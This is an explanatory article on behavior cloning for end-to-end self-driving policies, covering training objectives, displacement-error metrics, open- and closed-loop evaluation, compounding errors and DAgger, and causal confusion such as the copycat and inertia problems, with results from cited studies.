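# Behavior cloning from fleet driving data, and why developers rarely train on human comparisons of trajectories

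## How a car learns to drive from recordings

Behavior cloning trains a self-driving car's neural network to copy what human drivers did in recorded situations. The network, called the policy, turns what the car senses into a steering command or a planned path. Each stretch of recorded driving that it copies is called a demonstration. Behavior cloning needs a great many demonstrations, so fleet data, the driving that many customer or company vehicles record in ordinary operation, is valuable.

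In older self-driving systems, one module found the cars and pedestrians, another predicted where they would go, and a planner chose a path. Engineers designed the interfaces between them. An end-to-end system replaces these modules with a single network that turns camera images into a path, and developers usually train it by behavior cloning. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* (Chitta, Packer and colleagues, 2025) calls cloning "the dominant approach" for autonomous-vehicle policies, and *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most common method. Both groups include NVIDIA researchers, who are well placed to know, but neither statement is a count of what runs in production cars, and carmakers publish only parts of their training methods.

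### One recorded moment

A dataset from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows what a single training example contains. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe 4,021 segments of driving, each twenty seconds long, which they picked out for rare and difficult events. Take one moment from such a segment, with the car approaching an intersection. The input has these parts:

- one image from each of eight cameras, which together cover the full circle around the car;
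- a route command (go straight, go left or go right), which settles the branch to take at the intersection and leaves speed and lane changes open;
- the car's own positions over the past four seconds, at four per second, with its speed and acceleration.

The target is the car's actual positions over the next five seconds, again sampled four times per second, which gives twenty points. Each point records how many metres ahead of the car it is and how many metres to the left.

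The network takes the input and predicts twenty points. A loss function measures the gap between the predicted points and the driven ones as a single number. An algorithm called back-propagation then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each of the network's adjustable weights would shrink that number, and the training program moves each weight a small step in the better direction. The program repeats this for other recorded moments, in practice a batch at a time, until the predictions stop improving.

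Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the whole procedure as one objective:

minimize over θ:  (1/N) · Σᵢ L( yᵢ , π_θ(oᵢ) ),  for i = 1, …, N

N is the number of recorded moments. The observation oᵢ is everything the car sensed at moment i, including the route command, and yᵢ is what the driver did. The policy π has weights θ, and π_θ(oᵢ) is its prediction for that moment. If the network outputs positions as numbers, the loss L is some measure of the distance between the prediction and yᵢ. Systems built on language models often write the path as a string of tokens instead, and L is then large when the network assigns a low probability to the driver's tokens.

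The objective is an average of prediction errors, with no terms for collisions, traffic law or passenger comfort. The policy can learn about these only by imitating the recorded drivers, who mostly drove well.

The average counts every moment of driving equally. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) points out that real-world driving datasets are almost entirely uneventful, so a low average error can hide poor behavior in the few situations where it matters. When Xu and colleagues searched about 6.4 million miles of recent Waymo driving for rare, challenging events, their automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then discarded about 70 percent of that.

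### Why a recorded drive labels itself

Most supervised learning needs people to label the right answers, for example by drawing a box around each pedestrian so that a network can learn to find pedestrians. A driving log already shows what to do at a given moment, because the right answer is taken to be whatever the car did over the next few seconds. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) list this among the main advantages of *EMMA*, an end-to-end model from Waymo that needs only the car's future locations as supervision. The route command can also come from the log. In WOD-E2E, Waymo generated it by checking where the car went over the following ten seconds.

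A company whose cars are already on the road pays only to record, store and sort new examples. This is why cloning scales so well, and why any other source of training signal has to justify its cost by comparison.

Labels taken from recorded driving are only as good as the driving. If a driver brakes late, the training data treats late braking as the correct answer. The driver also isn't always a person. The segments in WOD-E2E come from a mixture of manual and autonomous driving, so a network that copies them is partly copying an earlier automated driving system.

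### Steering commands and trajectories

A policy can output either immediate control values for steering, throttle and brake, or a trajectory, which is a path with timing, usually given as a list of future positions called waypoints. Earlier work focused on predicting steering directly, while camera-based planners today generally produce waypoints, as Aich and colleagues note.

A separate piece of software, the controller, converts each planned trajectory into steering and pedal inputs. It carries out only the beginning of each plan. After the first command, the policy plans again from the car's new position, using new camera images. In the two simulators that Zhang and colleagues used, this cycle repeats every 250 or every 100 milliseconds. Each plan reaches seconds ahead, so most of it is never carried out.

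Trajectories are easier for people to judge than steering commands. Few people could say anything useful about a steering angle of three degrees, but a person can look at a planned path drawn over a map or camera image and object that it passes too close to a cyclist.

### Average displacement error

The usual score for a predicted trajectory is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted positions and those of a reference trajectory, normally the one the driver took. Suppose the driver went straight ahead at ten metres per second, and the network predicted a drift to the left:

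| Time | Driven position | Predicted position | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 m ahead | 10 m ahead | 0 m |
| 2 s | 20 m ahead | 20 m ahead, 1 m left | 1 m |
| 3 s | 30 m ahead | 27 m ahead, 4 m left | 5 m |

The ADE is (0 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2 metres. For comparison, Xu and colleagues count an ADE of 2.8 among the best results on Waymo's public leaderboard, where the scenes are deliberately hard.

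Two other predictions for the same three seconds also have an ADE of 2 metres. One stays in the middle of the lane, two metres behind the driven positions the whole way. The other runs two metres to the left of them, which on many roads means straddling the line into the next lane. They score the same because ADE measures only the distance between the plan and the recording and doesn't reflect what occupies the space in between.

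The definition of ADE creates two further problems. ADE compares a plan with one recorded future, although several would often have been fine, so a sensible lane change scores badly if the driver stayed in the lane. It also scores each point separately, so a plan can score well even if its points zigzag or require acceleration that no car could deliver. Zhang and colleagues found many such plans in practice.

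### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Computing ADE on recordings is a form of open-loop evaluation. The policy makes a prediction from recorded input, and the prediction is scored but doesn't affect what comes next. Even if it would have put the car in a ditch, the next image still comes from the human's drive. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's actions move the car and its cameras supply the next input, so a mistake affects the situations the policy faces afterward. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) treats closed-loop evaluation as the more faithful measure of driving quality for this reason, and adds that safety confines it to simulation. Companies with test vehicles and safety drivers also do it on roads, but most published comparisons come from simulators.

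Published results suggest that the difference between predicting recorded driving and driving well matters a good deal. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how they drove. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published figures for seven newer systems. The system with the smallest displacement error, 0.73 metres, had the second-worst closed-loop driving score, and the best driver had a middling error of 0.92 metres. Lower error went with better driving, but only weakly (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43), and seven systems are too few either to establish so weak a link or to rule out a moderate one.

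Zhang and colleagues ran a policy called VaVAM in a simulator reconstructed from real driving logs and measured how far its plans lay from the human path. The median distance was 1.2 metres in runs that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in runs that the policy completed, so the plans from the failed runs were closer to the human path. This is one policy in one simulator, and slow, crowded scenes might produce the same pattern by themselves, since short plans have less room to stray. Their second experiment is harder to explain this way. They smoothed the middle of each plan before it reached the controller and left the endpoint where it was. Smoothing changed the ADE by only about three centimetres on average, but VaVAM's closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6. For another policy, UniAD, the smoothed plans lay slightly further from the human path, and the score still rose from 27.8 to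 37.3.

Open-loop testing still has some value. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five models on more varied driving than the older benchmarks contain. The model with the largest displacement error also drove worst, and two that did well on recordings did well in the simulator. Part of the problem with open-loop tests is that they often score a plan by its distance from the recorded path. The NAVSIM benchmark instead scores a single four-second plan for collisions, leaving the drivable area, progress and comfort, while the surrounding traffic replays its recorded movements. This is still essentially open-loop, but Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and closed-loop driving across eight systems. Overall, the evidence suggests that ADE can reveal a bad policy but is a poor guide to which of several decent ones will drive best.

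Closed-loop scores also need to be interpreted with care, because they depend on a judgment about what counts as good driving. Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 simulated routes, has two scoring protocols that treat slow driving differently. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under one and 73.86 under the other.

### Demonstrations, rewards and comparisons

Developers can train a driving policy on demonstrations, numerical rewards, or comparisons. When a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road, the demonstration is the path the driver took, such as a four-second wait and then a wide pass. It shows one good path but gives no information about the alternatives. A numerical reward scores any behavior, including paths nobody has driven: minus ten for touching the cyclist, for example, and plus one for each ten metres of progress. Rewards let a policy improve on the drivers it learned from, but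 somebody must first write the scoring rule or train a network to stand in for it, and the policy will exploit whatever the rule leaves out. A comparison is a judgment that one candidate trajectory is better than another in the same situation, for example that waiting is better than squeezing past. It requires no scale or perfect answer, and it can capture a preference that people recognize but could not write as a formula. But it carries little information, because it doesn't show how much better the preferred path is or whether either path is good. Yang and colleagues write the three signals as an expert target y, a real number r, and a pair of a preferred and a rejected behavior. Methods such as direct preference optimization train a policy directly on such pairs. Developers can also let a safety rule or another AI model pick the better trajectory, so a system trained on "preferences"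 may not have used any human judgments.

### From ALVINN to fleet logs

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) steered a van with a small network trained on simulated road images, and training it on a human driver was still only a plan. In 2016 and 2018, researchers had networks that copied demonstrations to turn front-camera pixels into control commands, and planners that predict whole trajectories followed. Today openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, uses a camera network pre-trained on large-scale real-world driving, according to *Lao Siji* (2026). In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) update a deployed model from fleet logs, including the moments when drivers took over. The basic recipe has lasted almost four decades, but it remains to explain what limits a policy that learns by copying, and why developers trying to repair one rarely ask people which of two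 drives was better.

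## Why small errors grow into large ones

A cloned policy learns from situations that human drivers reached, but when it drives, it must act in situations that its own choices lead to. Researchers call this difference covariate shift.

Suppose the policy steers slightly too far left on a straight road. After a second the car is twenty centimetres left of where a person would have kept it, and the lane lines appear at a slightly different angle in the camera image. People mostly drive near the middle of the lane, so the training recordings contain few views like this one, and the network's next prediction is a little worse than usual. The car then drifts further, which makes the view less familiar and the following prediction worse again. By the time a wheel leaves the road, the recordings contain almost no relevant examples. Yang and colleagues explain why developers refine policies after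 cloning with a similar example, in which a small lane-centering error builds up until the car leaves the drivable area.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes driving as a feedback loop and attributes the gap between low error on recordings and poor driving to the resulting covariate shift. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabeling one photograph has no effect on the next.

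*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) uses a racing game to rule out some simpler explanations. A person drove a kart around a track, and a linear model learned to predict the steering from the game's images. The model was adequate for the task, and it wasn't overfitting, since its error on held-out data was close to its training error. Yet with the model steering, the kart still fell off the track three or four times per lap, and more training data didn't help. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) attributes the failure to the training laps, which were nearly all alike and contained little about recovering from a mistake. The paper reports the same problem in a Super Mario game. The expert always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so the cloned player often stayed stuck once it was right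 up against one.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. Take a drive of T steps, in which each step costs between 0 and 1. The policy π chooses a different action from the expert π* with probability ε, averaged over the situations that the expert reaches. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, then:

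J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The argument is short:

1. Until its first error, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's situations. The chance that its first error falls on step i is therefore at most εᵢ, its error rate at that step on the expert's drives.
2. The chance that it has made an error by step t is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ. That can't exceed Tε, which is the sum over the whole drive.
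3. After an error, assume the worst, which is that every step costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert. The expected extra cost at any one step is then at most Tε.
4. There are T steps, so the total extra cost is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum in the second line is only tε, and the total is about T²ε/2. The total reaches the full T²ε only if the errors occur at the start of the drive, where they affect the most later steps.

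The derivation treats each action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice between "left" and "right" better than a steering angle. It also assumes nothing about how the policy behaves in situations the expert never encountered, so its upper bound has to cover a car that never recovers from a mistake. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem that reaches quadratic growth, so nobody can improve the bound without adding assumptions, but errors may grow much more slowly on an ordinary road.

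### One minute of driving

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and has a 0.001 chance of error at each, or about one error every hundred seconds. A one-minute drive has 600 steps. If the car never recovers from an error, the chance that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, which reaches 45 percent by the end of the minute. Adding up these chances over all 600 steps gives an expected 149 steps off course. The approximation T²ε/2 gives 180 because it also counts errors made after the car is already off course.

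Now suppose the policy corrects every error within ten steps. At an average of 0.6 errors per minute, it loses at most about 6 steps per minute.

| Length of drive | T²ε/2 | Steps off course, no recovery | Steps off course, repair within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (600 steps) | 180 | 149 | 6 |
| 2 minutes (1,200 steps) | 720 | about 500 | 12 |
| 10 minutes (6,000 steps) | 18,000 | about 5,000 | 60 |

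Doubling the drive from one minute to two more than triples the loss without recovery, but only doubles it with recovery. (At ten minutes, the approximation exceeds the number of steps in the drive and is no longer meaningful.) The error rate is 0.001 throughout, so the difference comes entirely from how long each error lasts. Bagnell therefore suggests reading T as the time over which one mistake can propagate, rather than the number of decisions in the drive.

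Ross and colleagues express this with a recovery constant, u, which is the most extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterward. Their bound is then J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε, and with u = 10 it gives the 6 steps of the example. Here, however, ε is the policy's error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. The figure of 6 therefore depends on the policy being as reliable off course as it is in the middle of the lane, which recordings of good driving do not ensure.

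### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect on-policy data, meaning data from the situations that the policy gets itself into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works like this:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
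4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and retrain on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep whichever policy does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can share control with the policy, because a poor policy driving alone may spend its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

The guarantee is that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies

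J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) is a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the drive. ε_N is the average error, over the situations from all N rounds, of the best single policy that anyone could have picked in hindsight. If no available policy can copy the expert both in the lane and on the verge, ε_N is large and the guarantee is worth little. The proof also needs a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy as the rounds go on. Bagnell notes that researchers had proved this only for simpler methods such as linear predictors, although DAgger worked well in practice without it.

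Each round on the kart track added one lap of data, or about a thousand examples. The policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen. Plain behavior cloning did not improve with more data.

DAgger is harder to use with a human driver. The teacher in the Mario experiment was a planning program, which could easily label any situation. A person labeling during a drive has to turn a wheel that isn't connected to the car. As Bagnell describes it, the system records the teacher's steering angle but doesn't execute it. People steer by watching how the car responds and adjusting. If the driver turns right and the car keeps drifting left, the natural reaction is to turn harder, and the label may then be an exaggerated correction. Letting a real car keep drifting is also dangerous. Labeling a recording afterward is safer, but at ten decisions a second, a person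 who can't feel the car move has to supply 600 steering angles for each minute of driving.

People can act as the teacher in some settings. Bagnell reports that DAgger, with a human pilot as the teacher, produced a controller that flew through dense forest nearly as well as the pilot. In current driving research, though, software often replaces the human teacher. Yang and colleagues describe systems that let the policy drive and then take the training targets from a slowly updated copy of the policy, or from a parallel branch that imitates recorded experts. A human can also take the controls and correct the policy by driving, as in HG-DAgger, the variant that *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses in its experiments. The driver can then feel the effect of each correction. Customers' takeovers supply similar data.

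### Whether longer drives must be worse

The quadratic bound made cloning look fundamentally weaker than interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute this. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for assigning a low probability to what the expert did. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

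J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

J is now a reward, so higher is better. R is the largest total reward possible in a drive, |Π| is the number of policies considered in training, and n is the number of complete demonstration drives. The formula doesn't include the length of the drive.

The proof counts errors per drive instead of per step. Let p be the chance that the policy departs from the expert at least once during a drive. The policy's drive and the expert's are identical until the first departure, so p is the same on the expert's recorded drives as on the policy's own. The policy therefore loses at most R × p.

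This is consistent with the example of the one-minute drive, where the error rate stayed at 0.001 as the drive got longer, so p rose with every added minute. Foster and colleagues instead keep the number of demonstrations fixed. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, and under their assumptions this is enough to stop p from rising. If every step earns reward, R still grows with the length of the drive, so the bound grows in proportion to the length instead of its square. They also show that, without further assumptions about the policies, no interactive method can do better in general.

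This guarantee requires that the set of policies contain the expert, a condition called realizability, and that the policy share its parameters across time steps, as a single network does. If the expert makes different choices in the same situation, the guaranteed loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. If every step also earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the trajectory length.

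Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The cloned policies did no worse on longer tasks after reward was scaled for task length. The experts were trained by reinforcement learning, so a similar network could presumably represent them. That assumption is much less safe when the expert is a person.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) argues that the optimistic result does not hold for actions such as steering angles. A network can predict an angle to within a hundredth of a degree and still never match it exactly. If any mismatch counts as a departure, p is 1 and the result guarantees nothing. Measuring the size of the error instead avoids this problem, but a small error can then grow.

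They prove that the error can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. In their construction, any smooth, deterministic policy has an error in operation at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the error achievable on the expert's data, where H is the number of steps, until the error reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, ten seconds in the earlier example, 1.05ᴴ is about 131. A one-centimetre offset growing at this rate would reach 1.3 metres. The rate comes from the mathematical construction, not from a real car.

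Errors can grow even in a system that settles by itself, because the demonstrations don't fully determine how the system responds to the learner's actions. For example, two vehicles might both fit the demonstrations, yet the corrections that steady one would make the other swing wider and wider. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. A learner that does imitate the expert risks applying the wrong corrections. In simulations of such a system, sending no control signal produced larger errors than the learned policies at first, but smaller ones in the end.

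Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid exponential error growth. One is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before observing again. Another is a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise and can represent several distinct choices. Plain cloning also works if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations vary enough around the usual path. If the system itself may be unstable and the data lack this variation, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

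### Which assumptions fit driving

Driving easily meets one of Foster and colleagues' conditions because the same network makes every decision. Realizability is much more doubtful. A driver may react to a siren or to something seen a minute ago, and a policy with only a few seconds of camera images can't reproduce those decisions. Bagnell calls the assumption generally far too strict. Fleet drivers also differ from one another, and the same driver won't always choose the same gap in traffic, so the relevant guarantee is the weaker one for variable experts.

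The argument about continuous actions applies directly to planners that output positions as numbers. Planners that output the path as tokens are closer to the setting Foster and colleagues studied, but rounding a path to the nearest token introduces its own error, which Simchowitz and colleagues warn can also compound.

A car also doesn't return to its path without steering. At ten metres per second, a heading that is wrong by one degree carries it sideways by about 17 centimetres every second until somebody corrects it. This error grows steadily rather than exponentially, and whether it starts to grow faster depends on the policy's corrections. Human drivers keep the car stable, but plain cloning also needs well-spread demonstrations, and ordinary driving provides too few because nearly all of it happens close to the middle of the lane. Developers can supply some of the missing spread by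 shifting recorded images or paths and adding a recovery target.

On balance, the exponential result describes a real hazard for driving but predicts its size poorly. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' tests had continuous actions, as a car does, yet its errors did not grow with the length of the task. But the guarantee that error does not depend on task length requires conditions that human drivers are unlikely to meet.

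### Theory and measurements from 2026

Driving planners already predict several seconds ahead, as action chunking requires, but they replan too often to get the benefit of committing to a plan. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) suggests that commitment may not be necessary. It proves that a cloned policy's error can compound as fast as 2ᴴ, and that predicting the demonstrator's actions from past states reduces this compounding. A policy that acts on delayed observations gets exactly the same reduction as one that commits to a chunk. In a car, however, acting on delayed observations would mean responding late to a pedestrian who steps into the road, which is a serious risk to accept for smoother lane keeping.

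The controller that carries out the policy's commands also matters. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) analyzed robots whose controllers push toward a target position and damp the motion on the way. The guarantees against failure were weakest for stiff, lightly damped controllers and strongest for soft, heavily damped ones. A developer who chooses controller settings by the policy's prediction error alone can therefore choose the wrong ones. Car controllers differ from these, but the result is consistent with the improvement that Zhang and colleagues got from smoothing plans.

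*Learning When to Stop* (2026) lets the learner abstain partway through a task when conditions no longer resemble those in its training data. In driving, this is useful only if the car can stop safely or a person is ready to take over.

Most of this work concerns the worst case. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) instead measured what followed an action error in chunked robot policies, starting from many individual states. It was uncommon for the error to clearly die away. Where the measurements were clear enough to give a growth rate, the error often grew. Growth leveled off over longer periods, so a rate measured just after the error would overstate later growth. These rates may not carry over from robots to cars. The paper recommends exposing policies to deviations during training so that they learn to recover, because standard imitation can't be relied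 on to teach recovery.

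## Why cloned drivers learn the wrong cues

Covariate shift explains how a cloned policy's small errors grow, but not why the policy makes them. Many result from causal confusion, in which the policy acts on a cue that accompanies the driver's action without causing it. Recordings of good driving contain many such cues, and one of the most reliable is the car's own recent motion.

### The brake light on the dashboard

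*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's images include the dashboard, where an indicator light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. A mask hides the dashboard in the second network's images.

In the recordings, the light is on in nearly every image where the driver is braking and off in nearly all the others. The first network can therefore reach a low error with the rule "brake when the light is on", and training does little to make it detect pedestrians. On the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the rule never starts the braking. The second network has to detect the pedestrian, and it drives well.

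Testing on held-out recordings doesn't expose the bad rule, because the light and braking occur together in those recordings too. According to de Haan and colleagues, the symptom is that a policy with more information drives worse.

Cloning learns p(a | x), the probability that the driver takes action a given observation x. But a policy's actions change what it observes, so it needs p(a | do(x)), the probability of a when an intervention sets x. For example, a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes predicts braking, but if a mechanic turned it on with a hidden switch, the driver wouldn't brake. Ordinary recordings don't include such interventions.

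They demonstrated the effect in five simulated tasks: a car climbing a hill, a one-legged hopping robot and three Atari games. In one version of each task, the policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. In the other version, random noise replaced the number, or the screen stayed as it was. Policies in both versions reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The policies without the extra cue approached the expert's performance with more demonstrations, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy with the cue predicted the expert's moves better than the policy without it, but played worse.

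These tests show that causal confusion can happen, but they don't measure how common it is, because the researchers planted the cue. For driving, the researchers cite results that Dequan Wang and colleagues got in the video game GTA V. A policy given the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one without it (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But its distance score was about half as high, and it had roughly twice as many interventions and collisions. The collision counts had wide error margins, so the distance and intervention figures are stronger evidence.

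### Searching for the real causes

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to train policies for many possible sets of causes and then find out by experiment which set is right:

1. Describe each situation by n separate variables. For the Atari games, a network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Write each candidate causal graph G as a list of n ones and zeros, where a one means that the variable influences the expert's action. With 30 variables there are 2³⁰ candidates, or about a billion.
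3. Train a single network to serve all of them. For each training example, draw a random G, set the variables it leaves out to zero, and give the network both the remaining variables and G itself. In symbols, π_G(x) = f([x ⊙ G, G]), where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.
4. Intervene. Either let the policy for a particular G perform the task and record its total reward, or ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most.
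5. Fit a score with one weight per variable to the results, draw the next candidates mostly from the high-scoring graphs, and keep the best one at the end.

The score in step 5 makes the search feasible because it needs only n weights instead of a separate test of each graph. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, running candidate policies identified the true causes within tens of episodes. DAgger needed hundreds of expert labels on hill-climbing and tens of thousands on hopping to reach rewards similar to the expert-query version's. On the Atari games, running the policies helped but asking the expert didn't.

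The method depends on having variables that each describe one thing. When the researchers mixed the hill-climbing variables together, performance dropped. A street scene is much harder to separate into such variables than a Pong screen, and nobody would test candidate policies on a public road, where they could crash. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the solution only in "somewhat simpler synthetic settings".

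### Copying the last action

The false cue in driving is often the previous action. A policy can infer this action even when it isn't an input, because two successive images show whether the car is moving. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call reliance on this cue the copycat problem. They expect this problem when the expert's actions change little from one moment to the next and the policy can easily recover past actions from its input.

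Suppose a log contains twenty decisions, one per second, at a traffic light. The driver repeats the previous action 95 percent of the time, which means that the action changes once. A policy that simply repeats the last action would do this:

| Seconds | Light | Driver's action | Copying policy, tested on the log | Copying policy, driving the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Red | Brake | Brake (10 correct) | Brake |
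| 11 | Green | Go | Brake (wrong) | Brake |
| 12–20 | Green | Go | Go (9 correct) | Brake |

On the log, the policy predicts the driver's action correctly 19 times out of 20. Its one mistake, at second 11, doesn't affect the next prediction, because at second 12 the log supplies the driver's last action, which was "go". When the policy drives, the last action is its own, so it brakes at second 11 because it braked at second 10, and the car never starts moving.

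A policy that bases its decisions on the light and gets 90 percent of them right scores only 18 out of 20 on the log, but it will probably set off within a second or two of the light turning green. Training that minimizes average prediction error still selects the copying policy.

Wen and colleagues tested whether real clones do this on six simulated robots. They gave the policies joint positions but not velocities, so a policy needed at least two observations to work out how the robot was moving. They measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts' on all six robots. For the hopping robot, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. The clones exaggerated the experts' habit of continuing as before, and those that exaggerated it most tended to perform worst. Some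 clones controlling a running robot never moved it from its resting position.

### Cars that stay stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports the same failure in the CARLA simulator. A scripted driver with exact knowledge of the surrounding traffic recorded 100 hours of driving in one small town. The cloned policy received one camera image, the car's current speed and a route command. In the recordings, a stationary car almost always remains stationary at the next instant, so the policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. After stopping at a light, it often failed to set off again. The researchers call this the inertia problem, and they counted a drive as an inertia failure if the car had stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

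They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of inertia failures rose with the amount of data, and the best results in most scenarios came from only 10 hours. A detailed breakdown compares 10 hours with 100:

| Test conditions | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Timeouts, 10 h | Timeouts, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traffic, new town and weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |
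| Regular traffic, new town and weather | 56.7% | 42.7% | 6.0% | 28.0% |
| No traffic, new town, familiar weather | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Regular traffic, familiar town and weather | 83.3% | 87.3% | 0.3% | 3.0% |

In the first row, the extra data reduced collisions from 5.3 to 2.7 percent, but success fell sharply because so many cars ran out of time. The last two rows show that more data didn't always hurt. Random variation between training runs was large in heavy traffic, but for empty roads Codevilla and colleagues put it at about 4 percent, much too small to explain a 35-point fall.

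They attribute this to the variety in the data growing more slowly than the number of routine moments. All 100 hours came from the same town and the same program, so the result is a reason for caution about collecting more of the same driving. It is weaker evidence about a fleet that records many drivers in many cities.

### A planner without cameras

A planner can also score well on recorded driving by using the same shortcut. nuScenes is a public dataset of city driving that researchers have often used to compare planners by displacement error. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on the car's past path, speed, acceleration and a route command, without camera images or laser scans. Its average error was about 20 percent lower than the best earlier planners' error, although planners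 that used sensor data did better on predicted collisions.

A network without sensors can't react to a pedestrian, so a low displacement error on nuScenes is poor evidence that a planner is using its cameras. Speed is a bad guide to whether a car should stop, but it does help predict where the car can go. A car travelling at ten metres per second will be about ten metres further on a second later, whatever the driver decides. Developers therefore can't just remove past motion from the inputs, and current datasets such as WOD-E2E still include it.

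### What the remedies remove

The simplest fix is to withhold the history, as Waymo's ChauffeurNet planner did for a random subset of its training examples. A policy that receives no history has no past action to copy, but it also can't estimate how fast other cars are moving. More selective methods try to keep the useful part of the history.

**Speed prediction.** Codevilla and colleagues added a second output to their network that estimates the car's speed from the camera image. The policy still receives speed as an input but depends on it less, because the image features now also carry information about speed, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light. Some cars still got stuck, but in a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic. It hardly changed in regular traffic.

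Wen and colleagues used adversarial training to remove excess information about the previous action. An encoder turns recent observations into features, from which the policy predicts the next action. They train a second network, the adversary, to predict the previous action from the same features, and train the encoder to make that prediction fail. Because the next action is usually similar to the previous one, removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so the encoder is rewarded only for removing information that the next action doesn't already reveal. A further penalty limits the total information in the features.

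The full method raised the walking robot's reward from 592 to 1,296 (the experts scored 2,428) and the hopping robot's from 293 to 1,086 (the experts scored 1,780). The adversary alone more than doubled the hopping robot's reward, even though it made the error on held-out demonstrations more than ten times larger. The tests didn't include driving, and Wen and colleagues report that their gains with camera images were not yet significant.

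In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a memory module to predict the change in the driver's action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, from the current image and six earlier ones. On a scale where −1 is full braking and +1 is full throttle, the target is 0 when the driver holds the throttle at 0.3, and 1.5 when the driver goes from full braking to a throttle of 0.5. Knowing the previous action helps little in predicting these changes, so the module has to find the events that cause them.

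A second network then combines the module's features with the current image to choose the full action. Training this network doesn't update the memory module, which might otherwise relearn the shortcut.

Chuang and colleagues compared this design with others on the CARLA recordings from Codevilla's group, in which 69 percent of steps involved almost no change of action. They withheld the car's speed from every policy. The table gives the average number of successful drives in dense traffic, out of 100, in the familiar town:

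| Method | What it changes | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|
| Single image | Removes all history | 13.1 |
| Plain cloning with history | Nothing | 34.1 |
| Adversarial removal | Removes excess information about the last action | 31.2 |
| Random dropping of past images | Removes part of the history during training | 35.6 |
| Extra weight on key moments | Makes sudden changes of action count for more | 41.9 |
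| DAgger | Adds expert labels for the policy's own situations | 42.7 |
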